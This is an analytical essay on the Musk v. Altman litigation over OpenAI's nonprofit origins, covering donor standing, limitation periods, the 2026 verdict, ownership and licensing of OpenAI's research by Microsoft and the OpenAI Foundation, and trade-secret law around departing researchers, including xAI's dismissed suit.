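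That ruling leaves rather little difference between general and restricted gifts. Almost anyone who supported OpenAI in 2016 could say they were giving to a nonprofit that intended to share its work. A donor would still have to prove that he had made this a term of the gift, and Musk's evidence for that was disputed. OpenAI mentioned no agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax exemption, and it stated in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals would break no obligation to anyone else. These documents count against Musk, though OpenAI wrote them and had little reason to mention a promise that limited it.

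Musk also argued that the rule about general gifts applies only to gifts from members of the public, not to a founder's. The judge called this argument novel and unsupported, but did not need to decide it.

### The assurances and Brockman's notes

After Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI in September 2017, Altman and Brockman told him, directly and through Zilis, that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. In January 2018, Brockman still wrote that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

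After a conversation with Sutskever on 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they "truly want the b-corp" (benefit corporation). He went on, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting without him.

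Musk saw these notes as evidence of fraud because, in his view, they showed that the others had promised to keep the nonprofit while planning to abandon it. OpenAI has replied that he took the lines out of context, and that the remark about stealing concerned a plan to remove him from the board, which the others rejected. It also argued in court that the assurances were not statements of fact and came after Musk had given most of the money.

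The judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", which meant only that a jury was entitled to read them that way. They can also be read more innocently. "Cannot say that we are committed" may have been a reminder not to make a promise he might break, and "try our best" is weaker than a commitment. OpenAI formed its for-profit subsidiary 16 months after the notes, and the nonprofit controlled it. But the notes show that Brockman knew Musk might be relying on something that was no longer true.

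The dates would also have limited any damages for fraud, because only the rent Musk paid after leaving the board, about a quarter of his donations, clearly came after the assurances.

In March 2018 Altman shared plans for a new commercial venture, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" The judge counted this among the evidence that Microsoft may have knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties. She let that claim proceed, but dismissed Musk's claims that Microsoft had interfered with a contract and unjustly enriched itself.

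### When the time limits began

A claim filed too late fails even if it is otherwise sound. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust or fraud, and two for unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has unfairly kept a benefit. Each period began when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. He sued in August 2024, so the first two claims were too late if their periods began before August 2021, and the third was too late if its period began before August 2022.

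| Date | What Musk knew or received |
|---|---|
| 2017 | He began to suspect that he "was being swindled", as he later testified |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary; he did not reply |
| March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft announcement of OpenAI LP; he later asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment |
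| September 2020 | He wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and made his last payment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion; Musk says he discovered the wrong that year |

Musk's suspicion in 2017 is weak evidence that he sued too late, because Altman and Brockman then reassured him. The events of 2019 matter more, but Musk replied that OpenAI had told him too little about them. Altman had written that investors "should never expect a profit", but they could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk about the size of that cap or about the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property to the subsidiary.

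His public comments in September 2020 are harder to explain. He wrote that Microsoft's exclusive licence for GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open". Openness was one of the two conditions he says he attached to his gifts. If the three years began then, they ended in September 2023, about eleven months before he filed the federal case. Even his first lawsuit, in February 2024, would have been five months late.

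The rule is hard on donors when a charity changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' returns were capped. By the time the change was obvious, his earlier suspicions counted against him. A donor could argue that each major step, such as the investment in 2023, was a new breach with its own time limit. But charities need to know that an old gift will not lead to a lawsuit decades later, when the people who agreed its terms have forgotten them or died.

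Attorneys general have more time to sue. California's Government Code gives its attorney general ten years to bring most cases over charitable property, so a claim about a 2019 transfer could be filed as late as 2029.

### The trial

Musk's complaint contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge granted his request to "streamline" the case, leaving two claims for trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk had dropped both of his fraud claims, so no court decided whether the assurances were fraudulent. The jurors would also consider whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach of trust, but that claim could succeed only if the trust claim did.

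Dropping the fraud claims meant Musk no longer had to prove he had believed the assurances, which would have been awkward after his testimony about being swindled. But it also made Brockman's notes less useful, because whether a trust existed would have depended mainly on the terms of each gift, and most of the gifts came before the notes.

Musk asked for up to $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had donated. He wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted the court to restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

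The judge divided the trial into a phase on liability and a possible later phase on remedies. The Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explained that she also made the jury advisory, so she could consider its answers but would decide the case herself.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims had been filed too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). PBS reported that the judge immediately accepted their finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

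Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. They also did not decide OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the rule that a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes the alleged misconduct as Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival business.

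Musk and OpenAI's supporters can both overstate the verdict. Musk wrote afterwards that nobody following the case in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when they did it. The jury never found that they had, but its verdict does not clear OpenAI of the allegation either.

### What remains of the case

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected the appeal to be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and when Musk should have known about the alleged wrong is mainly a question of fact. An appeal would also carry a risk for other donors, because OpenAI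 could defend its victory by arguing that Musk never had standing, and the Ninth Circuit could then adopt a narrower rule on donor standing than the trial judge did.

The judge had set aside other claims for a second phase. Most allege violations of competition law, and the rest include unfair competition and false advertising. Swift (2025) reported in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* that she had dismissed Musk's racketeering claims in August 2025 but let OpenAI's counterclaims against him continue. In the counterclaims, OpenAI alleges that Musk's public offer of about $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 was a sham meant to disrupt its business.

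On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the competition claims, the counterclaims and everything else without a final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that an order could give Musk's competition claims a hearing, though the judge had been sceptical of them. Her scepticism may come partly from the trial, where she heard a great deal about how strongly AI companies compete.

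Musk answered the counterclaims in August. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that he responded to 127 allegations, denied having been "incensed" when he left OpenAI's board, and raised an unclean-hands defence of his own. Neither side had announced a settlement by early December.

### Should donors be able to sue?

The best argument for donor lawsuits is that attorneys general cannot watch every charity. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott et al., 2016) counted about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices, in a country with more than a million charities. A donor knows what she asked for, often notices when the charity does something else, and pays for her own lawyers.

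Understaffing in attorneys general's offices is a less convincing reason for donor standing in OpenAI's case, since two attorneys general examined its restructuring closely. Lawsuits on Musk's scale will probably always concentrate on famous charities, because only very rich donors can afford them. Disputes like the one over UCLA's professorship make a stronger case for donor standing, because an attorney general might reasonably consider them too small to pursue.

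*Musk v. Altman* also benefited the public by putting Brockman's notes, Microsoft's emails and the size of the investors' profit cap before a court, where other people could read them. Attorneys general can demand documents too, but they often settle without publishing what they find. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at the UCLA law school, argued on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the March 2025 ruling put pressure on the attorneys general to act. If she is right, a donor can influence a charity's restructuring even while losing in court.

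A drawback of relying on a donor is that he may have motives of his own. Musk's laboratory, xAI, competes with OpenAI and is a plaintiff in the same lawsuit. OpenAI (2026) stated in a court filing that the only remedy Musk requested in January was for the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. He later asked for the money to go to the charity instead. OpenAI also told the court that Musk had asked Brockman about a settlement two days before the trial. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America" (Reuters, *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows*, 2026).

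Even if OpenAI's allegations are true, they do not show that Musk's legal claim was wrong. A rival has a reason to harass a charity, but also the money to expose real misconduct. Likewise, OpenAI calls his $97 billion offer a sham, but Chan Loui argued in February 2025 that the nonprofit's board had a duty to consider whether accepting it would serve the mission better than OpenAI's own plan.

The court in *Holt* considered the danger of harassment but worried mainly about lawsuits from the general public. Trustees seemed safer because they are few and have duties to the charity. A donor has no such duties. The legal scholar Evelyn Brody, in *From the Dead Hand to the Living Dead* (2007), was wary of donor standing partly because it lets people keep some control over money they have given away, often after taking a tax deduction for it.

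A reasonable compromise would let donors enforce written terms but send any money they recover to a charity. Donors could then not profit personally from suing, but a rival could still benefit from distracting the people who run the charity. Courts could also require donors to notify the attorney general before suing, who could then take over a strong case or oppose a weak one. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* presents the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit duties. That criticism is fair, but Musk had difficulty partly because no single document stated his terms.

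Future donors can avoid that problem. A donor to a new laboratory could require the director's signature on the conditions, pay in instalments, and ask for a yearly report on what the laboratory has published and which assets it has transferred. The reports would make a gradual change easier to notice before the time limit expired. She could also copy the clause in *L.B. Research* and require any unspent money to go to another charity if the laboratory broke its promise. But that clause leaves nothing to recover once the laboratory has spent everything, and the most valuable result of her gift may be research that someone else now owns.

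## Who owns and who may use the research

In 2019, after creating the for-profit OpenAI LP in March, OpenAI transferred to it all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed with donors' money. OpenAI's representative testified to the transfer, and the order reproduced by FindLaw treats it as undisputed.

"All its employees" seems slightly exaggerated. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2020)*, the nonprofit's tax return for the following year, lists three people who worked full-time for the nonprofit alone. Siviq, which republishes the return as data, counts 11 employees. But the nonprofit was no longer doing much research itself. In the return, it claimed the language model GPT-3 as an achievement "through its control of OpenAI, L.P."

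In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said that a charity may change its plans as long as it reports the change on its annual returns, which OpenAI did.

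### What the charity should have received

A charity may sell its research or contribute it to a company, but it must get fair value in return. Otherwise private parties gain at the charity's expense, which tax law forbids. The price matters a great deal once outside investors own part of the company, but hardly at all if the charity owns the whole company, because it then still owns the research indirectly.

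Suppose a charity contributes research worth $100 million to a new company and investors contribute $100 million in cash. Each side should own half. If the two sides value the research at only $20 million, the investors get five-sixths of a company worth $200 million. Their share is then worth about $167 million and the charity's about $33 million.

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP and had a claim on whatever profits remained after investors and employees reached their caps. According to the tax return, it had "contributed assets" to the partnership, and contracts between the two had to be at arm's length (on terms strangers would accept) or better for the nonprofit. Neither the return nor the court's order gives a price for the intellectual property. The return values the nonprofit's intangible assets at zero, but this reveals little because accountants normally treat research as an expense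 and leave its results off the balance sheet.

At the 2026 trial, David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, said OpenAI had treated the nonprofit unfairly in transactions with the for-profit and Microsoft. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. If Coates was right, Schizer had not proved that the terms were unfair, though they may still have been. The court never decided whether the terms were fair.

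OpenAI's research would have been difficult to value well even in 2019. Appraisers can start from what the research cost, which gives at most about $130 million, roughly the total that donors gave the nonprofit. They can also compare similar sales, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind for a reported £400 million, though Google was buying a team as well as its research. A third method is to estimate future profits. A 1% chance of profits worth $100 billion would have made the research worth $1 billion, while a 0.1% chance would have made it worth $100 million, and nobody in 2019 could have said with confidence which figure was closer.

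It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's later success came from the research it transferred. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on computers that Microsoft supplied. Much of the earlier research was already public, so the nonprofit could not have sold anyone exclusive use of those ideas. Nor did the nonprofit own its staff, though a buyer would probably have paid most for them and their unpublished know-how.

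When OpenAI restructured again in 2025, Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An appraisal in 2019 would have involved a lot of guesswork, but it would have recorded what the directors thought they were giving up.

### Did the open-source promise bind anyone?

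OpenAI's founding documents committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", and its certificate of incorporation added "when applicable". This promise to let anyone use and change its code was weak, because "seek to" requires only an effort and "when applicable" lets the directors decide when to make one. An attorney general could perhaps have sued if the directors had ignored the promise completely. The mission that the Delaware Department of Justice described in 2025, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, doesn't mention open source.

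In its 2016 tax application, OpenAI wrote that it would regularly publish its results, share its software under open-source licences and play no role in developing commercial products. These statements described its plans to the tax authorities but gave the public no right to the research. Donors could have had such a right if they had made openness a condition of their gifts. Musk says he did, but the jury never reached that question.

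Microsoft's Kevin Scott seems to have taken OpenAI's openness seriously. In a 2018 email, he wondered whether the donors knew of Altman's plans and wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email shows what impression OpenAI had made on an outsider, but not that it had made a binding promise.

The founders had not planned to publish everything for ever. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk first sued. The exchange is good evidence that Musk did not expect complete openness, but other donors and recruits had seen only OpenAI's public statements.

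### The safety case for secrecy

Sutskever's email also gave a safety reason. If AI could improve very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a company can stop offering it as a product but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

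Critics answered that secrecy was also good for OpenAI's business. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, architecture and training data secret, citing both competition and safety. Secrecy makes it harder for independent researchers to look for dangers. It also concentrates the technology in a few companies, which the founders had wanted to prevent.

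Some of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft restricted openness for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 2019 OpenAI agreed not to open-source one model for a year, whether or not it was dangerous. When it announced new terms with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". This suggests that Microsoft's rights had limited such releases before, though OpenAI had already published the weights of two models in August 2025.

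The safety argument is strongest for the most capable models, whose dangers nobody yet understands well, and much weaker for old ones. GPT-3's weights were still secret in 2025, when anyone could download better models from other companies.

### When contracts run out

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, sets out a theory of why it matters who owns an asset even when people can sign a contract about its use. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). In this theory, the owner has residual control, which is the right to decide how the asset is used wherever the contract doesn't specify. A laboratory and its financier can agree on a budget, but they cannot describe an invention that nobody has made yet, so whoever owns the invention will decide how to use it. If the two sides negotiate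 over its use, the owner gets better terms because the owner can refuse and keep the invention.

Who will own the research affects how much effort people put into it. A researcher has less reason to spend a year on a risky idea if someone else will own the result and can refuse to reward her for it. Giving her ownership solves that problem, but the financier may then invest less. The theory therefore favors ownership by the side whose effort matters more and is harder to write into a contract.

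Hart and Moore also argued that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. If one person owns a lock and another owns its only key, either owner can hold out for most of the combined value of the lock and key.

The 2019 transfer makes some sense on this theory. Weights, training code and the staff who understand them are worth much more together than apart, and if the nonprofit had kept the code while the company employed the researchers, disputes could have delayed each new project. But the nonprofit could have licensed its research to the company for ten years instead of assigning it. In addition to controlling the company, it could then have refused to renew the licence. Investors would have disliked the risk of losing the research, and some might have refused to invest.

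### Research paid for by a customer

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole applied the theory to research in *The Management of Innovation* (1994). In their model, a customer who wants to use whatever the researchers invent pays them, because they have little money of their own. The contract cannot describe the invention, but it can settle who will own it. If the researchers own it, the customer must buy the right to use it, and the two sides share its value. If the customer owns it, he can use it without paying them more, so they put in less effort.

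Suppose an innovation is worth 100 if it succeeds. The probability of success is 0.5 if the researchers own the innovation and split its value equally with the financier, and 0.3 if the financier owns it.

| Owner | Chance of success | Financier expects | Researchers expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Financier | 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The total is larger if the researchers own the innovation, but the financier expects 30 if he keeps ownership and 25 if he gives it up. Researchers with cash could buy it from him. Ownership is worth 25 to them and giving it up costs him 5, so any price between 5 and 25 makes both sides better off. Researchers without cash cannot pay, so the financier keeps ownership and the total is 20 lower than if they owned the innovation.

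The researchers could try to pay the financier later with a larger share of the innovation, if a court could enforce such a promise. But a smaller share for themselves would weaken their own motivation. Suppose the chance of success falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.3 as the researchers' share falls from half to nothing. To match the 30 he already expects, the financier would need 75% of the value. The chance of success would then be 0.4, and the researchers would expect 10. Neither side would be worse off than under the financier's ownership, but the total of 40 would still be 10 below the best result.

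Aghion and Tirole saw a reason for researchers to seek joint funding, since another investor can supply the missing cash. Josh Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai found some support for their model in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2003), a study of about 200 biotechnology alliances. When small companies could not easily raise money by selling shares, their contracts gave more control to the large partner, and those projects were less successful. The partners were also more likely to renegotiate if the market later improved.

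OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft look similar. OpenAI gave Microsoft wider rights in 2021 and 2023, when it depended heavily on Microsoft for money and compute, and took some back after it found other investors. But Microsoft received only licences, whereas in the simple example the financier owns the research. Aghion and Tirole allowed for this by showing that the two sides may divide the rights according to who can make better use of them. Microsoft had a cloud business and many corporate customers, while OpenAI had the researchers.

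The model probably exaggerates how much researchers need to own. Google has owned DeepMind's work since 2014, yet Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program. Pay, reputation and the freedom to publish can motivate people who don't own their inventions.

### Microsoft's rights from 2019 to 2026

The court order outlines the first three agreements. The details of the last two come from OpenAI's announcements in October 2025 and on 27 April 2026, the second of which gives the current terms (OpenAI, 2026).

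| Agreement | What Microsoft may use | Exclusive? | End date | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | One model, for commercial use | Yes | After one year | None mentioned in the order; Microsoft had rights to profits |
| March 2021 | Wider commercial rights to new technology | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| January 2023 | Wider rights again | Yes, until AGI | 2030, or AGI if sooner | Reportedly 20% in each direction by 2025 |
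| October 2025 | Models and products, including those built after AGI; research methods | Yes, until AGI | Models and products: 2032. Methods: 2030, or verified AGI if sooner | Until a panel verifies AGI |
| April 2026 | Models and products; the announcement does not mention methods | No | 2032 | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

Both the nonprofit and OpenAI LP signed the 2019 collaboration agreement with Microsoft. In September 2020 the press reported that Microsoft had also obtained an exclusive licence for GPT-3. Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the following month include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to be about OpenAI. Microsoft did not legally own OpenAI, but an exclusive licensee that also supplies all the compute has many of an owner's advantages.

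The October 2025 agreement removed OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence and let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft had to keep its models below compute thresholds. The thresholds were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they restricted Microsoft little at first.

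On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement on Microsoft's blog, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive. They also said that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would host all "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models (those in which the system keeps no memory between requests), even if they came through Amazon.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft ended the exclusivity. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, attributes the change to OpenAI's plans to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. As a large shareholder, Microsoft can also gain when OpenAI sells through Amazon.

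### Models and methods

A company with rights to a model can run it, adapt it and sell access to it. To build a better one, the company also needs to know how the developers chose the training data, which experiments failed and how they kept the training stable.

The October 2025 agreement therefore treated research methods separately. It defined them as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and included models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft's rights to these were due to end in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft kept its rights to model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models for longer, because the agreement did not count these as research methods.

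Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted more than finished models. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he asked for an agreement that would give Microsoft OpenAI's "know-how", and wrote that spending so much money without "control of destiny" made no sense. His concern is understandable because models soon go out of date, and a company that can use only finished models has to rely on its supplier for the next one.

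Once Microsoft's research rights end, OpenAI can keep a powerful model from Microsoft by not releasing it, which gives OpenAI an incentive to keep such models internal. It could also have good safety reasons for doing so, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason mattered more.

It is unclear whether the April 2026 agreement ended Microsoft's rights to research methods or left the October terms for them in place.

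### The clause about artificial general intelligence

From 2019, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft let Microsoft profit from the products OpenAI made on the way to AGI, but Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment, it wrote that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). This arrangement was attractive for a charity because it could raise money without giving its investor the technology it cared about most.

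OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how to measure this, so people could reasonably disagree for years about whether a system qualifies. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a more precise definition, under which AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

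The new definition was easier to apply, but it measured earnings rather than the ability to do human work. A system could do most human work and earn little if competitors kept prices low, or it could earn $100 billion from a few narrow tasks. The definition also gave investors priority, since Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could earn enough to pay them in full.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). It had a reason to decide early, because it could then end Microsoft's rights or threaten to end them to get better terms. Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, and it had an incentive to argue that AGI was still years away however capable the models became.

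Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if the reported 20% share applied to all revenue, a year's delay in verification would have cost OpenAI about $8 billion. Each side would therefore have had a strong interest in who sat on the panel.

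In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and ended Microsoft's exclusivity. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. That is true for the payments and the exclusivity, but if the October terms for research methods still apply, a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to those methods.

OpenAI had already given up the most important part of the clause in October 2025, when it extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it commercially until the end of 2032, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement doesn't define. The Foundation's safety committee can still stop the release of a dangerous model, but the Foundation can no longer cite the arrival of AGI to end Microsoft's licence and share the technology another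 way.

In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wanted Musk's control to end before AGI made it dangerous. The AGI clause applied a similar idea to an investor, but at first it let OpenAI decide whether the milestone had been reached. The panel corrected that weakness, and the companies dropped most of the arrangement six months later. In return, OpenAI received benefits including a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds. The clause might also have led to years of litigation at a critical time. A fixed end date in 2032 is less ambitious, but it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI.

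### What the Foundation may use

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, regained some access to the research in October 2025. Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the Foundation, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission. These include advanced research, intellectual property, models, technical support and OpenAI Group employees' time. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The contract cannot end without the Foundation's written consent.

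In some ways these rights are better than Microsoft's, because they cover staff and unreleased research and have no end date. If the Foundation wants outside scientists to examine an unreleased model for dangerous behaviour, it can ask OpenAI Group to provide the model and engineers to help, and its own board can settle any dispute over whether the request is necessary.

Publishing the model would be much harder. The same paragraph requires any arrangement for sharing research or intellectual property to preserve the value of what is shared. OpenAI Group could therefore object to releasing the weights or a detailed description of its methods, since both are trade secrets. The Foundation can probably use the research for safety work or medical projects under a confidentiality agreement, but paragraph 13 doesn't restore the founders' promise to seek to share the research with everyone.

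The Foundation also has to request the research it wants. Most of its directors sat on OpenAI Group's board at the time of the agreement, and people who run both organisations may be reluctant to make expensive demands of the company. The attorney general can go to court over a breach of the memorandum, but would find it difficult to force the Foundation to request research it says it doesn't need.

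OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries still own the research. The Foundation must approve any sale of their material assets, but the memorandum doesn't mention licences, through which Microsoft obtained its rights.

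## What employees take with them and what their departure can force

OpenAI Group owns its code and weights, but the researchers who made them know how they did it and can resign. Trade-secret law limits what they may take to a new employer but rarely stops them from leaving. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which forced the board to reverse a decision.

### Skill and secrets

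An employee who leaves can take the general skill and experience she gained in the job, even if her employer paid for her to gain them, but not the employer's trade secrets. A researcher who has learned to spot early that a training run is going wrong can use that skill anywhere. She may not take the file that lists the exact settings of her employer's best run, or write those settings out from memory.

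A lot of what she knows falls between the two. If she spent six months on a method that failed, her former employer can claim that knowledge as a secret, but she can't forget it. She will probably look doubtful if a new colleague suggests the same method, and a court probably couldn't stop her.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an employer must prove that it had a secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it improperly or had a duty to keep it confidential. A recent ruling makes it harder to prove that a secret existed in California and the other western states. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had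 told jurors that the defendant must prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered.

### Why California lets people leave

Many employers would rather have staff promise not to join a rival, which saves them from proving any of this. California has treated most such promises as void since 1872, with a few exceptions, such as promises made by someone selling a business. Its courts also refuse to stop an employee from taking a new job just because she would inevitably use her former employer's secrets there.

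In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts did enforce them. In his account, engineers who changed jobs took unwritten know-how with them, and the whole region learned faster.

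Companies would not have chosen this arrangement for themselves. Suppose each company in a region loses 5 when its own engineers leave and gains 8 from engineers who arrive from the others. Free movement makes every company better off by 3. But any single company would prefer to stop its own staff from leaving and still gain the 8, and if they all did that, nobody would gain anything. California's rule prevents companies from restricting their staff in this way.

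Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming tested part of the argument in 2009. They found that after Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, its inventors changed employers about 8% less often, relative to inventors in states whose rules stayed the same. This is good evidence that non-competes keep people in their jobs, but weaker evidence for Gilson's larger claim, because Silicon Valley had other advantages, including Stanford University and plentiful venture capital.

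The rule has mixed effects on a charitable laboratory. If the laboratory's purpose is to spread knowledge, departing staff help it do so. But they may spread the general idea of a method that it keeps secret because the method is dangerous. The laboratory also cannot use a non-compete to keep researchers when a company offers them far more money.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

Musk's laboratory xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's trade secrets. xAI amended its complaint in October, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to try again.

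The third version of the complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on Grok 4, xAI's main model. In a separate lawsuit, xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files soon after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. The judge in that case issued a temporary restraining order and found that xAI was likely to succeed against Li, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden recounts in *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*. The finding was preliminary and concerned only Li, so xAI still had to connect OpenAI to what he did.

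xAI tried to do so through a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that his slides described its training recipes, which of them had worked best and what had gone wrong, and that the first slide included the words "confidential material". xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking him to present a past project, and that the engineers who listened must have known they were hearing xAI's secrets.

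Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. She held in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* that asking a candidate about previous work is a routine part of hiring. If such questions counted as inducement, employers would risk a lawsuit at every interview.

Lin also found no good reason to infer that the interviewers knew they were hearing trade secrets. xAI's argument from the "confidential" label on the first slide depended on three assumptions. The first was that Li showed the label or read it aloud, although xAI did not allege that he displayed the slides. The second was that the interviewers took "confidential" to mean confidential to xAI, although it could also have referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. The third was that they recognised the material as a trade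 secret, not just as sensitive company information. Lin pointed to an innocent explanation at each step that xAI had not ruled out. She did not use numbers, but if each assumption were 60% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three being true would be about 22%.

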